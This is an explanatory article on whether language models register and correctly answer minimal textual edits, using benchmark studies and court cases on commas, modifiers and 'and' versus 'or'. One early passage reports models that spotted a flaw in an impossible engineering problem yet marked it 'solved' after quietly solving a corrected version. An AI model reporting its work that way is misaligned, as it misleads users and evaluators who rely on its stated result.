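# Do Language Models Notice Textual Differences That Courts Treat as Decisive?

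## What would it mean for a model to notice a decisive difference?

The exact wording of a contract, a statute or an insurance policy determines who owes what to whom, and courts have sometimes decided a case on a single comma or on the choice between "and" and "or". Lawyers and the public now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to read these texts. A lawyer can rely on such a program only if its answers change when a decisive detail changes and stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes.

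Take an invented clause from an insurance policy for tradespeople, in two versions:

- The insurer will pay for tools stolen from a vehicle if the vehicle was locked **and** parked in a garage.
- The insurer will pay for tools stolen from a vehicle if the vehicle was locked **or** parked in a garage.

A plumber locks her van, leaves it on the street overnight and finds it empty in the morning. Her insurer has to pay if the clause uses "or", but not if it uses "and". The two versions form a *minimal pair*, two texts that are identical except for one small edit. This edit is *decisive* because it changes the legal result. Replacing "in a garage" with "inside a garage" is an edit of similar size, but it is *harmless* because the result stays the same.

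### Registering, judging and answering

"Noticing" can refer to three abilities. A model *registers* the difference if, when shown both versions, it can report that "and" has become "or". It *judges* the difference correctly if it can tell that this change could decide a claim and that the change to "inside" could not. It *answers* correctly if it gives the plumber the right answer about her van when shown only one version, and does so again when shown only the other version in a separate conversation.

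Recognizing a difference and answering correctly are separate abilities. A model can answer correctly under each version without comparing them, just as a claims handler who has only read the "or" policy can still apply it. A model can also register a detail, explain what is odd about it, and then give an answer that doesn't take it into account.

The clearest evidence of that last failure comes from engineering. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One version in each pair is solvable, and the other is physically impossible because of one changed value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. Both versions give a gauge reading for the beam's left end, which the other data imply lifts by 3.49 mm. The reading in the solvable version agrees, but the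 reading in the flawed version shows the end moving down by 2.84 mm. Fourteen models received the problems with no warning that some might be flawed, and had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject the flawed version in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies pointed out the flaw, but in 11 the model then solved its own corrected version and marked the original "solved". AI raters classified these replies without a human check, though numerical comparisons supported the finding about the corrected problems. A program that reads only the status field would get "solved" every time. The insurance equivalent would be a model noting the unusual "or", treating it as a misprint, and entering "not covered" in a spreadsheet.

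Some recent models did not do this. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed versions. Sonnet 5, an older model, mostly failed at judging. On 14 of the 30, it ran the check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Skill at the ordinary task only loosely predicted how many flawed versions a model would reject. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 standard test problems and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed versions, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7.

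*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models understand a condition but fail to follow it. The paper alters well-known puzzles and competition problems so that the familiar solution no longer works. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model treated the phrase as "temporarily infertile" and produced the Fibonacci growth sequence anyway. On 34 altered competition problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct understood the new condition 76% of the time, and QwQ-32B, which writes out long reasoning before answering, did so 82% of the time. When they understood the condition, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered correctly 59% of the time and QwQ-32B 49%. The margins of error overlap, so this difference may be noise, but both models often gave wrong answers even after understanding the condition.

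### Two opposite errors

If we judge a model by its answers, it can fail in two ways. It can keep its answer when an edit changes the legal result, for example by turning the plumber down under both "and" and "or". It can also change its answer when nothing relevant has changed, for example by paying her under "in a garage" but not under "inside a garage". A model's *sensitivity* is how often its answer changes correctly after a decisive edit. Its *stability* is how often its answer stays the same after a harmless edit or a rewording of the question.

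Work on image recognition gives a reason to measure both, because programs designed to ignore small changes can also ignore the ones that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied programs that read handwritten digits and had been hardened against small disturbances of the image. The researchers made small changes that did alter the digit. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but the hardened programs still reported a 3. One program had a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy under any disturbance up to a set size, but it agreed with human readers only 12% of the time on images that the researchers had altered by hand within that size.

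Language models differ greatly from digit readers, so nobody should assume the percentages apply to them. But the risk is the same. A vendor who tunes a contract tool until no typo or rephrasing changes its answers may also be tuning it to ignore the "or". Yang and Wang found a related trade-off in the opposite direction when they retested four models, offering "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" as the status and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, and three solved fewer of the valid ones.

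Very small edits can make a model change its answer for no good reason. *perturber* (2026), a paper on software that makes meaning-preserving edits, lists twelve cases in which a correct answer became wrong after an edit as slight as a doubled space or a typo. In each case, a separate model had rated the two texts as equivalent. Because the cases were selected, they show that this happens but not how often.

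Minimal pairs are well suited to catching both errors. The term comes from linguistics, where it usually means two words that differ in a single sound, such as "bat" and "pat". In research on grammar, it means a grammatical sentence paired with an ungrammatical one that contains a single mistake, which is roughly the definition in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025). In a legal pair, both versions are grammatical and only the legal result may differ. Two versions are needed because a model can too easily get one clause right by accident. A model that rejects every claim is correct about the van under "and", so only the "or" version reveals that it ignores the wording.

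*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to ten existing test collections. Experts made small edits that typically changed the right answer, such as replacing "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career, which reversed the order of two events. The paper's consistency measure gives a model credit only if it handles every version correctly. Even on ordinary accuracy, models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues note that failure on such a set shows that a model goes wrong near a given text, but a model that succeeds may still fail on edits nobody tried.

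### How a model reads a clause

A model can pick up a difference as small as a comma or a two-letter word. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and averages about four characters of English, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. A comma is often its own token. Each token reaches the model as a number, so "and" and "or" have different numbers, and even "red" with a space before it can have a different number from "red" without one. This step doesn't discard any of the text, which is also why a doubled space can have an effect.

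In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) deleted all punctuation from test questions for several small open models. On a test of finding facts in long passages, accuracy fell from 42% to 38% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 37% to 32% for Mistral-7B. On multiple-choice exam questions, it fell by only about one percentage point. These models therefore do use punctuation. But removing all of it makes the text strange, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would use one particular comma to work out which items in a list a condition governs.

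How a model uses its tokens depends on its training, which consists mostly of predicting the next token from the ones before it, across very large amounts of text. After each prediction, the model's internal numbers are corrected slightly. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar and a great many facts, and it also learns strong patterns in what text usually follows what. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued from the training task alone that models should be more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. The results for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, fitted this argument closely. It counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but only 17% when the answer was 29, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, presumably because people write "30" more often. In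 *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1, an early model built to reason before it answers. It did much better overall, but still did better on probable text than on improbable text.

If nearly every theft clause in a model's training text has "and" where the plumber's policy has "or", the "or" is an improbable word there, and the model is drawn toward reading the clause as though it said "and". The model could therefore register the "or" and still answer wrongly.

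Riddles show this pull in more recent models. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 well-known riddles and changed a detail in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days later. Nine models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, while people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. The more of a riddle the models could recite from memory, the better they did on the original and the worse they did on the altered version, which is roughly what one would expect if they were relying on recall instead of reading. All nine ran with extended reasoning off, so the figures probably overstate the problem for models that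 use it. Even without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles correctly.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reports the same thing with the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a game-show contestant does better by switching doors. In the paper's variant, the contestant wants one particular sheep instead of the car and does better by keeping the original door, but several models still recommended switching.

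### Where file comparison runs out

Software that compares two drafts and marks every changed character has existed for decades. It is hard to beat at registering differences because it is cheap and does not overlook a comma. But it marks "inside" and "or" the same way, so in a long lease after several rounds of negotiation, someone still has to decide which changes could cost money.

A measure of difference could score each change by how much it matters, but a general result proved by Tramèr and colleagues implies that building a fully reliable one is as hard as answering the legal questions themselves. If a measure always placed texts with the same legal result closer together than texts with different results, anyone who had it could settle a new case by finding the nearest decided example. Plain word overlap falls short of this standard. *LexFlip* (2026), a set of minimal pairs from two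 Quebec statutes, makes edits such as changing *doit* ("must") to *peut* ("may"), and its pairs still average 0.93 on an overlap scale with a maximum of 1.

File comparison also needs two files, and often there is only one. The plumber, for example, has only her own policy. The other version is at most the usual wording, which the model has learned to expect but a file comparison program has no access to.

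How often there is a second file to compare depends on the job. Ariai, Mackenzie and Demartini (2024), in *Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain*, list contract review, drafting and pre-merger checks among the uses of language software in law. A contract reviewer may have an earlier draft or a standard form, so all three abilities matter. A lawyer researching a statute usually has only the text in force and needs the right answer from it. In drafting, a model that tidies a sentence can make a decisive edit itself. Some judges have also consulted chatbots about what words mean, and an answer that changes with the phrasing of the question is of little use to them.

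The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) found that 62% of Texas attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier, most commonly for legal research. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of attorneys at law firms reported using AI at least once a week.

The models now available are newer than those in most of the published experiments. In late November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, and even Yang and Wang's October study predates those models. Results can age quickly. A single gain between versions deserves some caution, because Yang and Wang found two clear gains from an older version of a model to a newer one and could reproduce only one of them on retesting. Still, on their 30 impossible problems, Claude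 Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Opus 5 rejected 23 and Opus 5.5 rejected all 30.

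## Which commas and modifiers have decided cases?

The plumber's policy was an easy example because nothing else in it weighed against the word "or". Judges interpreting a disputed comma also consider the rest of the text, its history and earlier decisions, any of which can outweigh the comma. Several famous "comma cases" rest only partly on the comma. Anyone building a test for models from these cases needs to know how much the comma contributed to each decision, because an edit copied from a case is decisive only if the comma decided that case.

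### A missing comma in Maine

Maine requires employers to pay one and a half times the regular rate for work beyond 40 hours a week. An exemption removes that right from workers whose jobs involve the "canning, processing, preserving, freezing, drying, marketing, storing, packing for shipment or distribution" of farm produce, meat and fish products, or perishable foods. Five delivery drivers sued Oakhurst Dairy for unpaid overtime. They drove perishable food to customers but did not pack it, so the case depended on how the words at the end of the list group together:

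- The drivers' reading: storing, [packing for (shipment or distribution)]. Only packing is exempt, so the drivers keep their right to overtime.
- The dairy's reading: storing, [packing for shipment] or [distribution]. Delivering food is exempt too, so the dairy owes no overtime.

In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit said that a comma after "shipment" would have settled the argument in the dairy's favor, because "distribution" would then clearly have been a separate exempt activity. Without the comma, the judges had to look at other clues, which pointed both ways.

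The dairy's best argument was that a list normally has a conjunction before its last item. The only conjunction in this list is the "or" before "distribution", so if "packing" is the last item, as the drivers claimed, the list has no conjunction in the usual place. The dairy also argued that "shipment" and "distribution" are synonyms, so the drivers' reading, "packing for shipment or distribution", would be repetitive. The drivers replied that a company ships goods through an outside carrier and distributes them with its own trucks. The judges noted that the dairy's own organization chart seemed to treat the two as separate activities.

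The drivers' best argument was about word endings. Every activity that is certainly exempt, from "canning" through "packing", ends in "-ing". "Shipment" and "distribution" don't, which suggests that they have the same grammatical role and both name purposes for which someone might pack food.

The dairy argued that the missing comma might mean nothing, because Maine's drafting manual tells legislative drafters to leave out the comma before the last item in a series. But the manual also warns them to be careful when an item in the series has a modifier, as "packing" does here. The First Circuit added that most other states and both houses of Congress appear to give their drafters different advice. The same missing comma would therefore be stronger evidence in a federal statute than in a Maine one, and a reader who sees only the sentence can't know this.

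The judges also considered the exemption's purpose and history and found neither decisive. They settled the case with a Maine rule that courts read ambiguous wage laws generously to protect workers. That rule favored the drivers' narrower reading of the exemption, so the court reversed the lower court's judgment for the dairy.

The missing comma made the clause ambiguous, and the court used the rule about workers to resolve the ambiguity. Before turning to the drivers' arguments, the judges remarked that they might have leaned toward the dairy if the text had offered nothing more. A model that answers "the drivers win because there is no comma" names the right winner but gives the wrong reason, and it could easily misjudge the same clause where no such rule applies.

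### A comma that one regulator read two ways

In a Canadian contract dispute, the comma was present and the regulator relied on it. Thirteen months later, the regulator reversed its decision without deciding whether its reading of the comma had been correct.

Rogers, a cable company, hung its lines on utility poles in New Brunswick under a 2002 agreement with the telephone company Aliant. It paid $9.60 per pole per year. A power company owned many of the poles, and in 2004 it began billing Rogers $18.91, with increases to $28.05 planned. In January 2005 Aliant gave notice that it would end the agreement in February 2006, 16 months before the first five years were up.

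Section 8.1 provided that the agreement "shall continue in force for a period of five (5) years", and it went on: "and thereafter for successive five (5) year terms, unless and until terminated by" a year's written notice from either party. In simplified form, the two readings were:

- Aliant's: [five years, and thereafter successive five-year terms], unless terminated by a year's notice. Either company can leave at any time if it gives a year's warning.
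- Rogers's: [five years], and thereafter [successive five-year terms, unless terminated by a year's notice]. Notice only stops the agreement from renewing when a term runs out.

Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC (2006), sided with Aliant and called the clause "clear and unambiguous". It reasoned that the comma before "unless" made the notice provision apply to everything before it, including the first five years. Apart from the punctuation, it noted that the clause sets no deadline for notice, which one would expect if notice could take effect only at the end of a term. Rogers objected that a five-year term means very little if either side can terminate on a year's notice.

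Rogers then asked for a review and produced the French version of the agreement. The regulator had approved the standard form in both languages in 2000. The French text requires notice "un an avant l'expiration du contrat" (one year before the contract expires), which rules out Aliant's reading. Aliant pointed out that the two companies had never signed the French text. The CRTC (2007) answered that it had imposed the standard form as a regulator and considered both versions equally authoritative. It preferred the French version because it had only one possible meaning, which matched one of the two possible meanings of the English. It withdrew its earlier ruling and said it did not need to reach a conclusion about punctuation.

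The dispute became known as the million-dollar comma. Early reports put the extra cost to Rogers at more than $2 million, but Cartt.ca, a news site for the Canadian cable and telecom industry, reported that Rogers put it at about $700,000. Rogers won the argument about the clause but did not get the old price back, because the CRTC also found that it had no authority over poles belonging to a power company.

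The dispute is weaker evidence about commas than its fame suggests. One decision gave the comma real weight, but the regulator's final decision rested on a different ground, which a model given only the English clause could not have found.

### Commas in a bankruptcy statute

A comma came closer to deciding the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Ron Pair Enterprises, Inc.* (1989). A company had filed for bankruptcy owing the government about $52,000 in unpaid taxes, penalties and interest. The government held a tax lien, a claim on the company's property that arises by law, without an agreement. The property was worth more than the debt, and the Court had to decide whether the government could also collect the interest that built up after the filing.

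The Bankruptcy Code allows a creditor in that position "interest on such claim, and any reasonable fees, costs, or charges". The next words are "provided for under the agreement under which such claim arose". A tax lien has no agreement behind it, so everything depended on whether those last words apply to interest:

- Five justices: [interest on such claim], and [any reasonable fees … provided for under the agreement]. The government gets its interest.
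- Four justices: [interest on such claim, and any reasonable fees …] provided for under the agreement. The government does not.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, pointed to the commas on either side of "interest on such claim" and to the words "and any" after it. He wrote that together they made interest independent of what followed, and that the provision "cannot be read in any other way". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's dissent reprinted the provision without the comma after "claim", in effect creating a minimal pair, and argued that the majority could read it as it did "only because of the comma".

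O'Connor thought a comma was too weak a basis for that conclusion. She quoted an 1837 decision that called punctuation "a most fallible standard by which to interpret a writing". She also cited cases in which the Court had ignored or changed a statute's punctuation to carry out what Congress intended. In one of them, from 1899, the Court applied a qualifying phrase to earlier words even though commas set those words apart.

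The comma alone may not have made the difference, although O'Connor suggested it did. The majority started from what it considered the natural reading of the sentence, and it relied on "and any" as well as on the commas. It also quoted a lower court's examples of how Congress might have written the opposite rule. The example closest to the real text drops both the comma and the word "any", so it doesn't show the effect of dropping only the comma. Four justices believed that the sentence without its comma would deny the government its interest, and the other five did not say whether they agreed. In a test item based on this case, the meaning of the original sentence would be well documented, but the meaning of the version without the comma would be disputed.

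### Quotation marks that the Court overrode

In *U.S. National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993), the question was whether a law still existed. The position of the quotation marks clearly pointed to one answer, but a unanimous Supreme Court refused to follow the punctuation.

A 1916 statute let national banks in towns of up to 5,000 people act as insurance agents. A bank relied on it to sell insurance to customers across the country from its branch in Banks, Oregon, population 489. Insurance agents' associations sued. The appeals court then asked whether Congress had accidentally repealed the provision in 1918, a question the parties had not pressed.

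Whether the insurance provision was still law depended on where Congress had put it in 1916. In the 1916 Act, Congress introduced an amendment to section 5202, an older provision that limited banks' debts, and followed it with several paragraphs inside a single pair of quotation marks. The insurance provision was in those paragraphs. In 1918 Congress replaced section 5202 with a version that contained only the debt limits.

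- By the punctuation: section 5202 = [debt limits + several other paragraphs + insurance provision]. The insurance provision disappeared in 1918.
- By the Court's reading: section 5202 = [debt limits]. The insurance provision belongs to a different law, the Federal Reserve Act, and is still in force.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the punctuation led to the first result, but all the other evidence supported the second. The 1916 Act mentioned only the Federal Reserve Act in its title, and its layout matched that of a 1913 law on the same material. A neighboring paragraph inside the same quotation marks used the phrase "this Act" in a context where it could only mean the Federal Reserve Act. The Court concluded that someone had put the quotation marks in the wrong place by mistake.

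Justice David Souter's opinion also gives the Court's clearest statement of how much punctuation counts. He wrote that the meaning of a statute "will typically heed the commands of its punctuation", but that an analysis "based only on punctuation is necessarily incomplete". The bankruptcy case is compatible with this, because the majority there thought that the commas agreed with the wording and saw nothing elsewhere in the Code against them. In Souter's case, only the quotation marks supported a reading that the structure, language and subject matter of the Act weighed against.

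A model that has learned to treat every punctuation mark as binding would interpret many commas correctly but would get this case wrong, because it would conclude that the insurance law had been repealed.

### How far a modifier reaches

Many disputes that look like disputes about commas are really about modifiers, phrases that limit or describe other words. A modifier at the end of a list might apply to the last item or to all of them. Suppose the plumber has another policy, covering "phones, laptops and tools kept in a locked van", and a thief takes her phone from a café table. Courts have two canons, or rules of thumb, that lead to opposite results:

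- The *last-antecedent rule*: phones, laptops and [tools kept in a locked van]. The insurer pays for the phone.
- The *series-qualifier canon*: [phones, laptops and tools] kept in a locked van. The insurer does not pay.

An antecedent is the word or phrase that a modifier refers back to. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the first rule its standard modern wording in *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003), writing that a limiting phrase "should ordinarily be read as modifying only the noun or phrase" right before it. The Court added that other signs of meaning can overcome the rule. For the second rule, courts often quote *Reading Law*, a 2012 treatise by Justice Antonin Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner. In its wording, a modifier at the end of a series "normally applies to the entire series" when the nouns or verbs form "a straightforward, parallel construction".

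### An elevator operator's old job

Pauline Thomas had worked as an elevator operator for six years when her job disappeared in 1995. She applied for disability benefits because of heart disease and neck and back problems. An administrative judge found that she could still operate an elevator and rejected her argument that the scarcity of such jobs made her unable to do her old work. Under the statute, a person qualifies only if she cannot do her "previous work" and cannot do "any other kind of substantial gainful work which exists in the national economy".

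- The Social Security Administration: [previous work] … [any other kind of … work which exists in the national economy]. Thomas can do her old job, so she gets nothing, even if nobody hires elevator operators.
- Thomas: [previous work … any other kind of … work] which exists in the national economy. An old job that has vanished does not count against her.

The appeals court agreed with Thomas because the phrase "any other kind" seemed to make her previous work one example of work that exists in the economy. Scalia, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, answered with the example of parents who leave their teenage son alone for a weekend. They warn him that they will punish him if he throws a party or does anything else that damages the house. If he throws a party, they can punish him even if the house is undamaged.

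The holding in *Barnhart* is narrower than this persuasive example suggests. Under the doctrine then in force, the Court had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Court found that it was, and expressly left open whether the statute required that reading. A test that marked Thomas's reading as wrong would go further than the Court did.

### Two cases, one author, opposite groupings

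In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), five words determined a minimum prison sentence. Federal law sets a ten-year minimum for possessing child pornography if the defendant has an earlier state conviction for certain crimes. The statute lists "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct" and then adds "involving a minor or ward". Avondale Lockhart had an earlier conviction for sexual abuse, but the victim was an adult, his 53-year-old girlfriend. Without the minimum, the sentencing guidelines recommended 78 to 97 months. With the names of the crimes shortened, the justices grouped the words like this:

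- Six justices: [aggravated abuse], [abuse], or [abusive conduct involving a minor or ward]. The ten-year minimum applies.
- Two justices: [aggravated abuse, abuse, or abusive conduct] involving a minor or ward. The ten-year minimum does not apply.

In *Lockhart v. United States*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court relied first on the last-antecedent rule. She imagined a baseball manager who asks scouts for a defensive catcher, a quick-footed shortstop, or a pitcher from last year's champions. Only the pitcher has to come from that team. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent (Kagan, 2016) began with a friend who hopes to meet "an actor, director, or producer involved with the new Star Wars movie", a request in which the actor must also be involved with that movie.

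Both examples sound right, although the two lists have much the same grammar. One difference is that the catcher and the shortstop already have their own descriptions, whereas "actor" and "director" are bare nouns. Sotomayor made the related point that a modifier is harder to carry back across a list whose entries take effort to process. The meaning of the items also matters. Kagan accepted that a friend who hopes to meet "a President, Supreme Court Justice, or actor involved with Star Wars" would be happy with any president, because the modifier makes no sense with the first two items. In her view, a modifier normally applies to every item in a parallel list if it makes sense with all of them, as "involving a minor or ward" does with the three crimes.

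The majority also argued from context. Chapter 109A, a nearby part of the federal criminal code, has sections headed "Aggravated sexual abuse", "Sexual abuse" and "Sexual abuse of a minor or ward", in that order, and the disputed list follows almost the same pattern if the modifier applies only to the last item. Kagan replied that the chapter contains a fourth crime missing from the list, and that the list's third item uses different words from the chapter's third heading. She also cited a Senate report from the year Congress first adopted the language, which described it as covering "any State child abuse law". Each side accused the other of making part of the list redundant, and each had a point, since the first two crimes are examples of the third on Kagan's reading, and the first and third are examples of the second on the majority's.

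LawProse, which publishes lessons on legal writing, counted the two opinions among the most thoroughly textualist the Court had ever issued, yet the justices still disagreed. Adams Drafting's *Another Syntactic-Ambiguity Cautionary Tale (As If We Really Needed One)* called the last-antecedent rule "a convenient fiction that is put aside whenever it proves inconvenient". That is a little unfair, because courts have always said the rule can be overridden, but it is a reasonable warning to anyone who hopes to use the rule to write an answer key.

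Five years later, Sotomayor again wrote for the Court, which this time applied the modifier to the whole series. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), a man who had received unwanted text messages sued Facebook under a law against automatic dialing equipment. The law defines such equipment as having the capacity "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called ..." and to dial those numbers. Facebook's system stored his number but did not use a number generator to store or produce it.

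- Facebook: [store or produce telephone numbers], using a … number generator. Its system falls outside the law.
- Duguid: [store telephone numbers] or [produce telephone numbers, using a … number generator]. Storing and dialing numbers is enough, so the law applies.

Duguid's reading would have made the ban much broader, as SCOTUSblog explained, because it would have covered equipment with the capacity to store numbers and dial them. All nine justices ruled for Facebook. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2021), the Court applied the series-qualifier canon and reasoned that it would be odd to read the modifier as covering only part of the short, unified clause it follows. The Court also relied on the comma. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but, according to Oyez, warned against leaning too heavily on the canon.

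Duguid invoked the last-antecedent rule, but it probably did not help him, because the words just before the comma are "telephone numbers to be called". To win, he needed the modifier to apply to the earlier verb "produce" but not to "store".

The two decisions are easier to reconcile than their labels suggest. "Store" and "produce" are bare verbs that share a single object, so it is hard to apply a modifier to only one of them. The crimes in Lockhart's statute are longer phrases, and the majority believed it had found the pattern Congress copied them from. Still, the Court's 2021 opinion quoted a passage from *Reading Law*, reproduced in Data Protection Report's *To be or not to be an autodialer* (2021), that Kagan had quoted in her 2016 dissent. A lawyer who relied on that passage would have predicted Facebook correctly and Lockhart incorrectly.

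### What a comma before the modifier adds

The dialing law also has a comma before its modifier, unlike the statute in Lockhart. SFist's *A man went after Facebook for sending him an unwanted text* (2021) quotes the Court's principle that a comma before a modifier "is evidence that the qualifier is supposed to apply" to everything listed before it. The CRTC used much the same principle in 2006 when it let either company end the pole agreement at any time.

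The idea is that the comma detaches the modifier from its nearest neighbor, so that it refers back to the list as a whole. It is an odd idea as a matter of ordinary punctuation. Style manuals describe a comma as a slight break, and a break is not an obvious way to tie a phrase more firmly to words further off. The effect also depends on where the comma stands. Consider three versions of the plumber's second policy:

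- Phones, laptops and tools kept in a locked van. The two canons conflict, and the phone may or may not be covered.
- Phones, laptops and tools, kept in a locked van. The comma is evidence that the phone, too, had to be in the van.
- Phones, and any laptops or tools kept in a locked van. As in the bankruptcy case, the comma and "and any" separate the phone from the condition, so the insurer pays for it.

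A model cannot rely on a simple rule that a comma always widens or always narrows a modifier's reach. The comma widens the reach in the second version and helps to narrow it in the third. In the Maine overtime law, a comma would have made "distribution" a separate item.

Even in the right position, a comma may only add to a case that was already strong. In the Facebook decision, the court had two other reasons that did not depend on the comma. Deleting it from the statute might well have left the result the same, which would make the deletion a harmless edit despite the attention the comma received.

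The reverse edit would have had an equally uncertain result. If Congress had written "abusive sexual conduct, involving a minor or ward", Lockhart could have argued that the comma extended the condition to all three crimes, but the headings in Chapter 109A would still have counted against him. In the Maine case, the First Circuit removed that uncertainty by saying what one more comma would have done. The same small edit can decide one case and be outweighed by context in another, and a reader often needs more than the sentence to know which will happen.

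## Which single words have decided cases?

Judges sometimes dismiss a punctuation mark as a mistake, as the Supreme Court did with the misplaced quotation marks of 1916, but they are less willing to dismiss a word. Even so, swapping one small word for another doesn't always change the legal result. In two recent disputes over "and", the losing side would probably have lost under "or" as well. In an older English case, however, changing "or" to "and" would have saved a gift of about a quarter of a million pounds.

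### Two canons that reach across a document

Under one canon of interpretation, courts presume that a repeated term keeps its meaning and that a change of term signals a change of meaning. The meaning of a word can therefore depend on text that may be pages away. Suppose clause 3 of the plumber's policy pays for tools stolen from "a vehicle", and clause 9 excludes tools left overnight in "a motor vehicle". A thief steals the tools from her trailer overnight. Because the drafter used two terms, a court would presume that "vehicle" includes some things without motors, so clause 3 covers the tools in the trailer and clause 9 does not exclude them.

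If "motor" is deleted from clause 9, she loses whether or not a trailer is a vehicle. If it is, the exclusion applies to her, and if it isn't, she was never covered. The deletion is decisive, but a reader could not tell that from clause 9 alone.

The other canon is that courts should give every word some effect. If the policy requires a van to be "locked and secured", the insurer can argue that "secured" must add something to "locked", such as an alarm. The plumber can reply that people write "null and void" without meaning two different things. Courts apply both canons on the assumption that the drafter was careful, and they abandon either one when the rest of the text strongly supports a different reading.

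### "Does not have A, B, and C"

The two canons pulled in opposite directions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). Federal law sets minimum sentences for many drug crimes, but a "safety valve" lets a judge go below the minimum if the defendant meets five criteria. Under the first, the court must find that the defendant "does not have":

- (A) more than 4 criminal history points, leaving out points from one-point offenses;
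- (B) a prior 3-point offense; and
- (C) a prior 2-point violent offense.

The points come from the federal Sentencing Guidelines. An earlier prison sentence of more than 13 months normally adds three points, and one between 60 days and 13 months adds two. Mark Pulsifer pleaded guilty to distributing methamphetamine and faced at least 15 years in prison. He had two earlier three-point offenses, so he had A and B but not C.

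The government read the criterion as requiring that a defendant have none of A, B and C. Pulsifer read it as excluding only defendants who have all three. The last two columns show whether a defendant meets the criterion on each reading.

| A | B | C | Government's reading | Pulsifer's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | meets it | meets it |
| yes | no | no | fails | meets it |
| no | yes | no | fails | meets it |
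| no | no | yes | fails | meets it |
| yes | yes | no (Pulsifer) | fails | meets it |
| yes | no | yes | fails | meets it |
| no | yes | yes | fails | meets it |
| yes | yes | yes | fails | fails |

Six justices sided with the government, though Justice Kagan's majority opinion accepted that grammar allows both readings. "Don't drink and drive" forbids only the combination, while a hospital that tells a patient not to "eat, drink, and smoke" before an operation is forbidding each of the three. People can tell which meaning is intended because of what they know about driving and surgery, so the majority looked at what A, B and C are.

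Its main argument was that Pulsifer's reading would leave A with no effect. Three points plus two points is five, so anyone with both B and C must also have A. If that is right, the second-to-last row of the table is empty, and a list containing only B and C would exclude exactly the same people as the full list.

The majority also thought his reading sorted defendants badly. A defendant with five violent three-point offenses would meet the criterion because he had no violent two-point offense, while a defendant with one of each would fail it.

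Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the disputed row of the table is not empty. The Guidelines don't count points for sufficiently old convictions, so in his view a defendant could have a three-point offense and a two-point violent offense on his record and still have a score of zero. Kagan answered that an offense that adds no points isn't a three-point offense. The surplus-words argument therefore depended on whether any defendant could be in that row, and a reader needs both the statute and the Guidelines to determine that.

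Gorsuch relied on the canon about changed terms. Three of the other four criteria use "or" where Congress wanted a single trait to disqualify a defendant, so he thought "and" should have a different meaning. The majority doubted that drafters keep track of such common words and said that courts mostly apply the canon to terms "with some heft and distinctiveness".

The dissent had good evidence about ordinary meaning, which is what the words would convey to a competent speaker who isn't a lawyer. The government had conceded in lower courts that Pulsifer's reading was the most natural one. In a survey described in a brief to the Court, the largest share of participants read a sentence with this structure his way. A model that gives Pulsifer's reading of the bare sentence may reflect ordinary usage accurately and still be wrong about the law.

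The choice affected thousands of people. According to a Sentencing Commission analysis that Gorsuch cited, about 66% of drug offenders would have been eligible for the safety valve on Pulsifer's reading, compared with 44% on the government's. Eight months after the decision, the Eleventh Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court that had previously read the clause Pulsifer's way, applied the ruling to Navorias Sapp. It agreed with the government that the trial judge had been wrong to sentence him to seven years when the minimum was 15.

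Gorsuch thought Congress would have settled the matter for the government if it had written "A, B, or C". Kagan suspected that the two sides would then have swapped grammatical arguments. She imagined a chef who buys broccoli if his supplier "does not have spinach, eggplant, or cauliflower", which most likely means he buys it only if the supplier has none of the three. The same chef places an order if the restaurant "does not have meat, produce, or bread", which most likely means he orders if any one of them has run out.

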